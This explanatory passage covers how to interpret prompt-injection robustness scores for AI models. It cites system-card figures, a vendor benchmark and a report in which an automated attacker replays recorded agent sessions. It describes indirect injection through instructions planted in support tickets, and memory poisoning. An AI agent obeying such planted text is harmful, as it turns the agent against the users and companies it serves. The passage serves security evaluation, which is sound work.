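Developers publish security results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The indirect injection figure matters much more for the support agent, because its attackers put their instructions in the tickets it reads.

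A robustness score of 97.13% means about one failure in every 35 cases. If each case is a single independent attempt, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The same score is far more reassuring if each case already allows an adaptive attacker many attempts. A company comparing models therefore needs to know the number of attempts per case as well as the score.

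A result of zero successful attacks also depends on the test. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims to be the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and promotes the benchmark for its high success rates, so the benchmark's average success rate isn't a neutral estimate of risk. But even one confirmed success would show that the model isn't immune, despite results of zero on other benchmarks.

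*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan took 85 recorded sessions with coding and personal agents and replayed each one on the Beam model from the point where an outsider could have planted text. An automated attacker called Shade wrote the injections. According to the report, comparisons between models need caution because a session recorded with one model can lead to odd behaviour in another, and because Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models.

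Each attack also had to achieve its goal within a single agent turn. This makes success easier to check but excludes most of the slower attacks on the support agent, such as memory poisoning.
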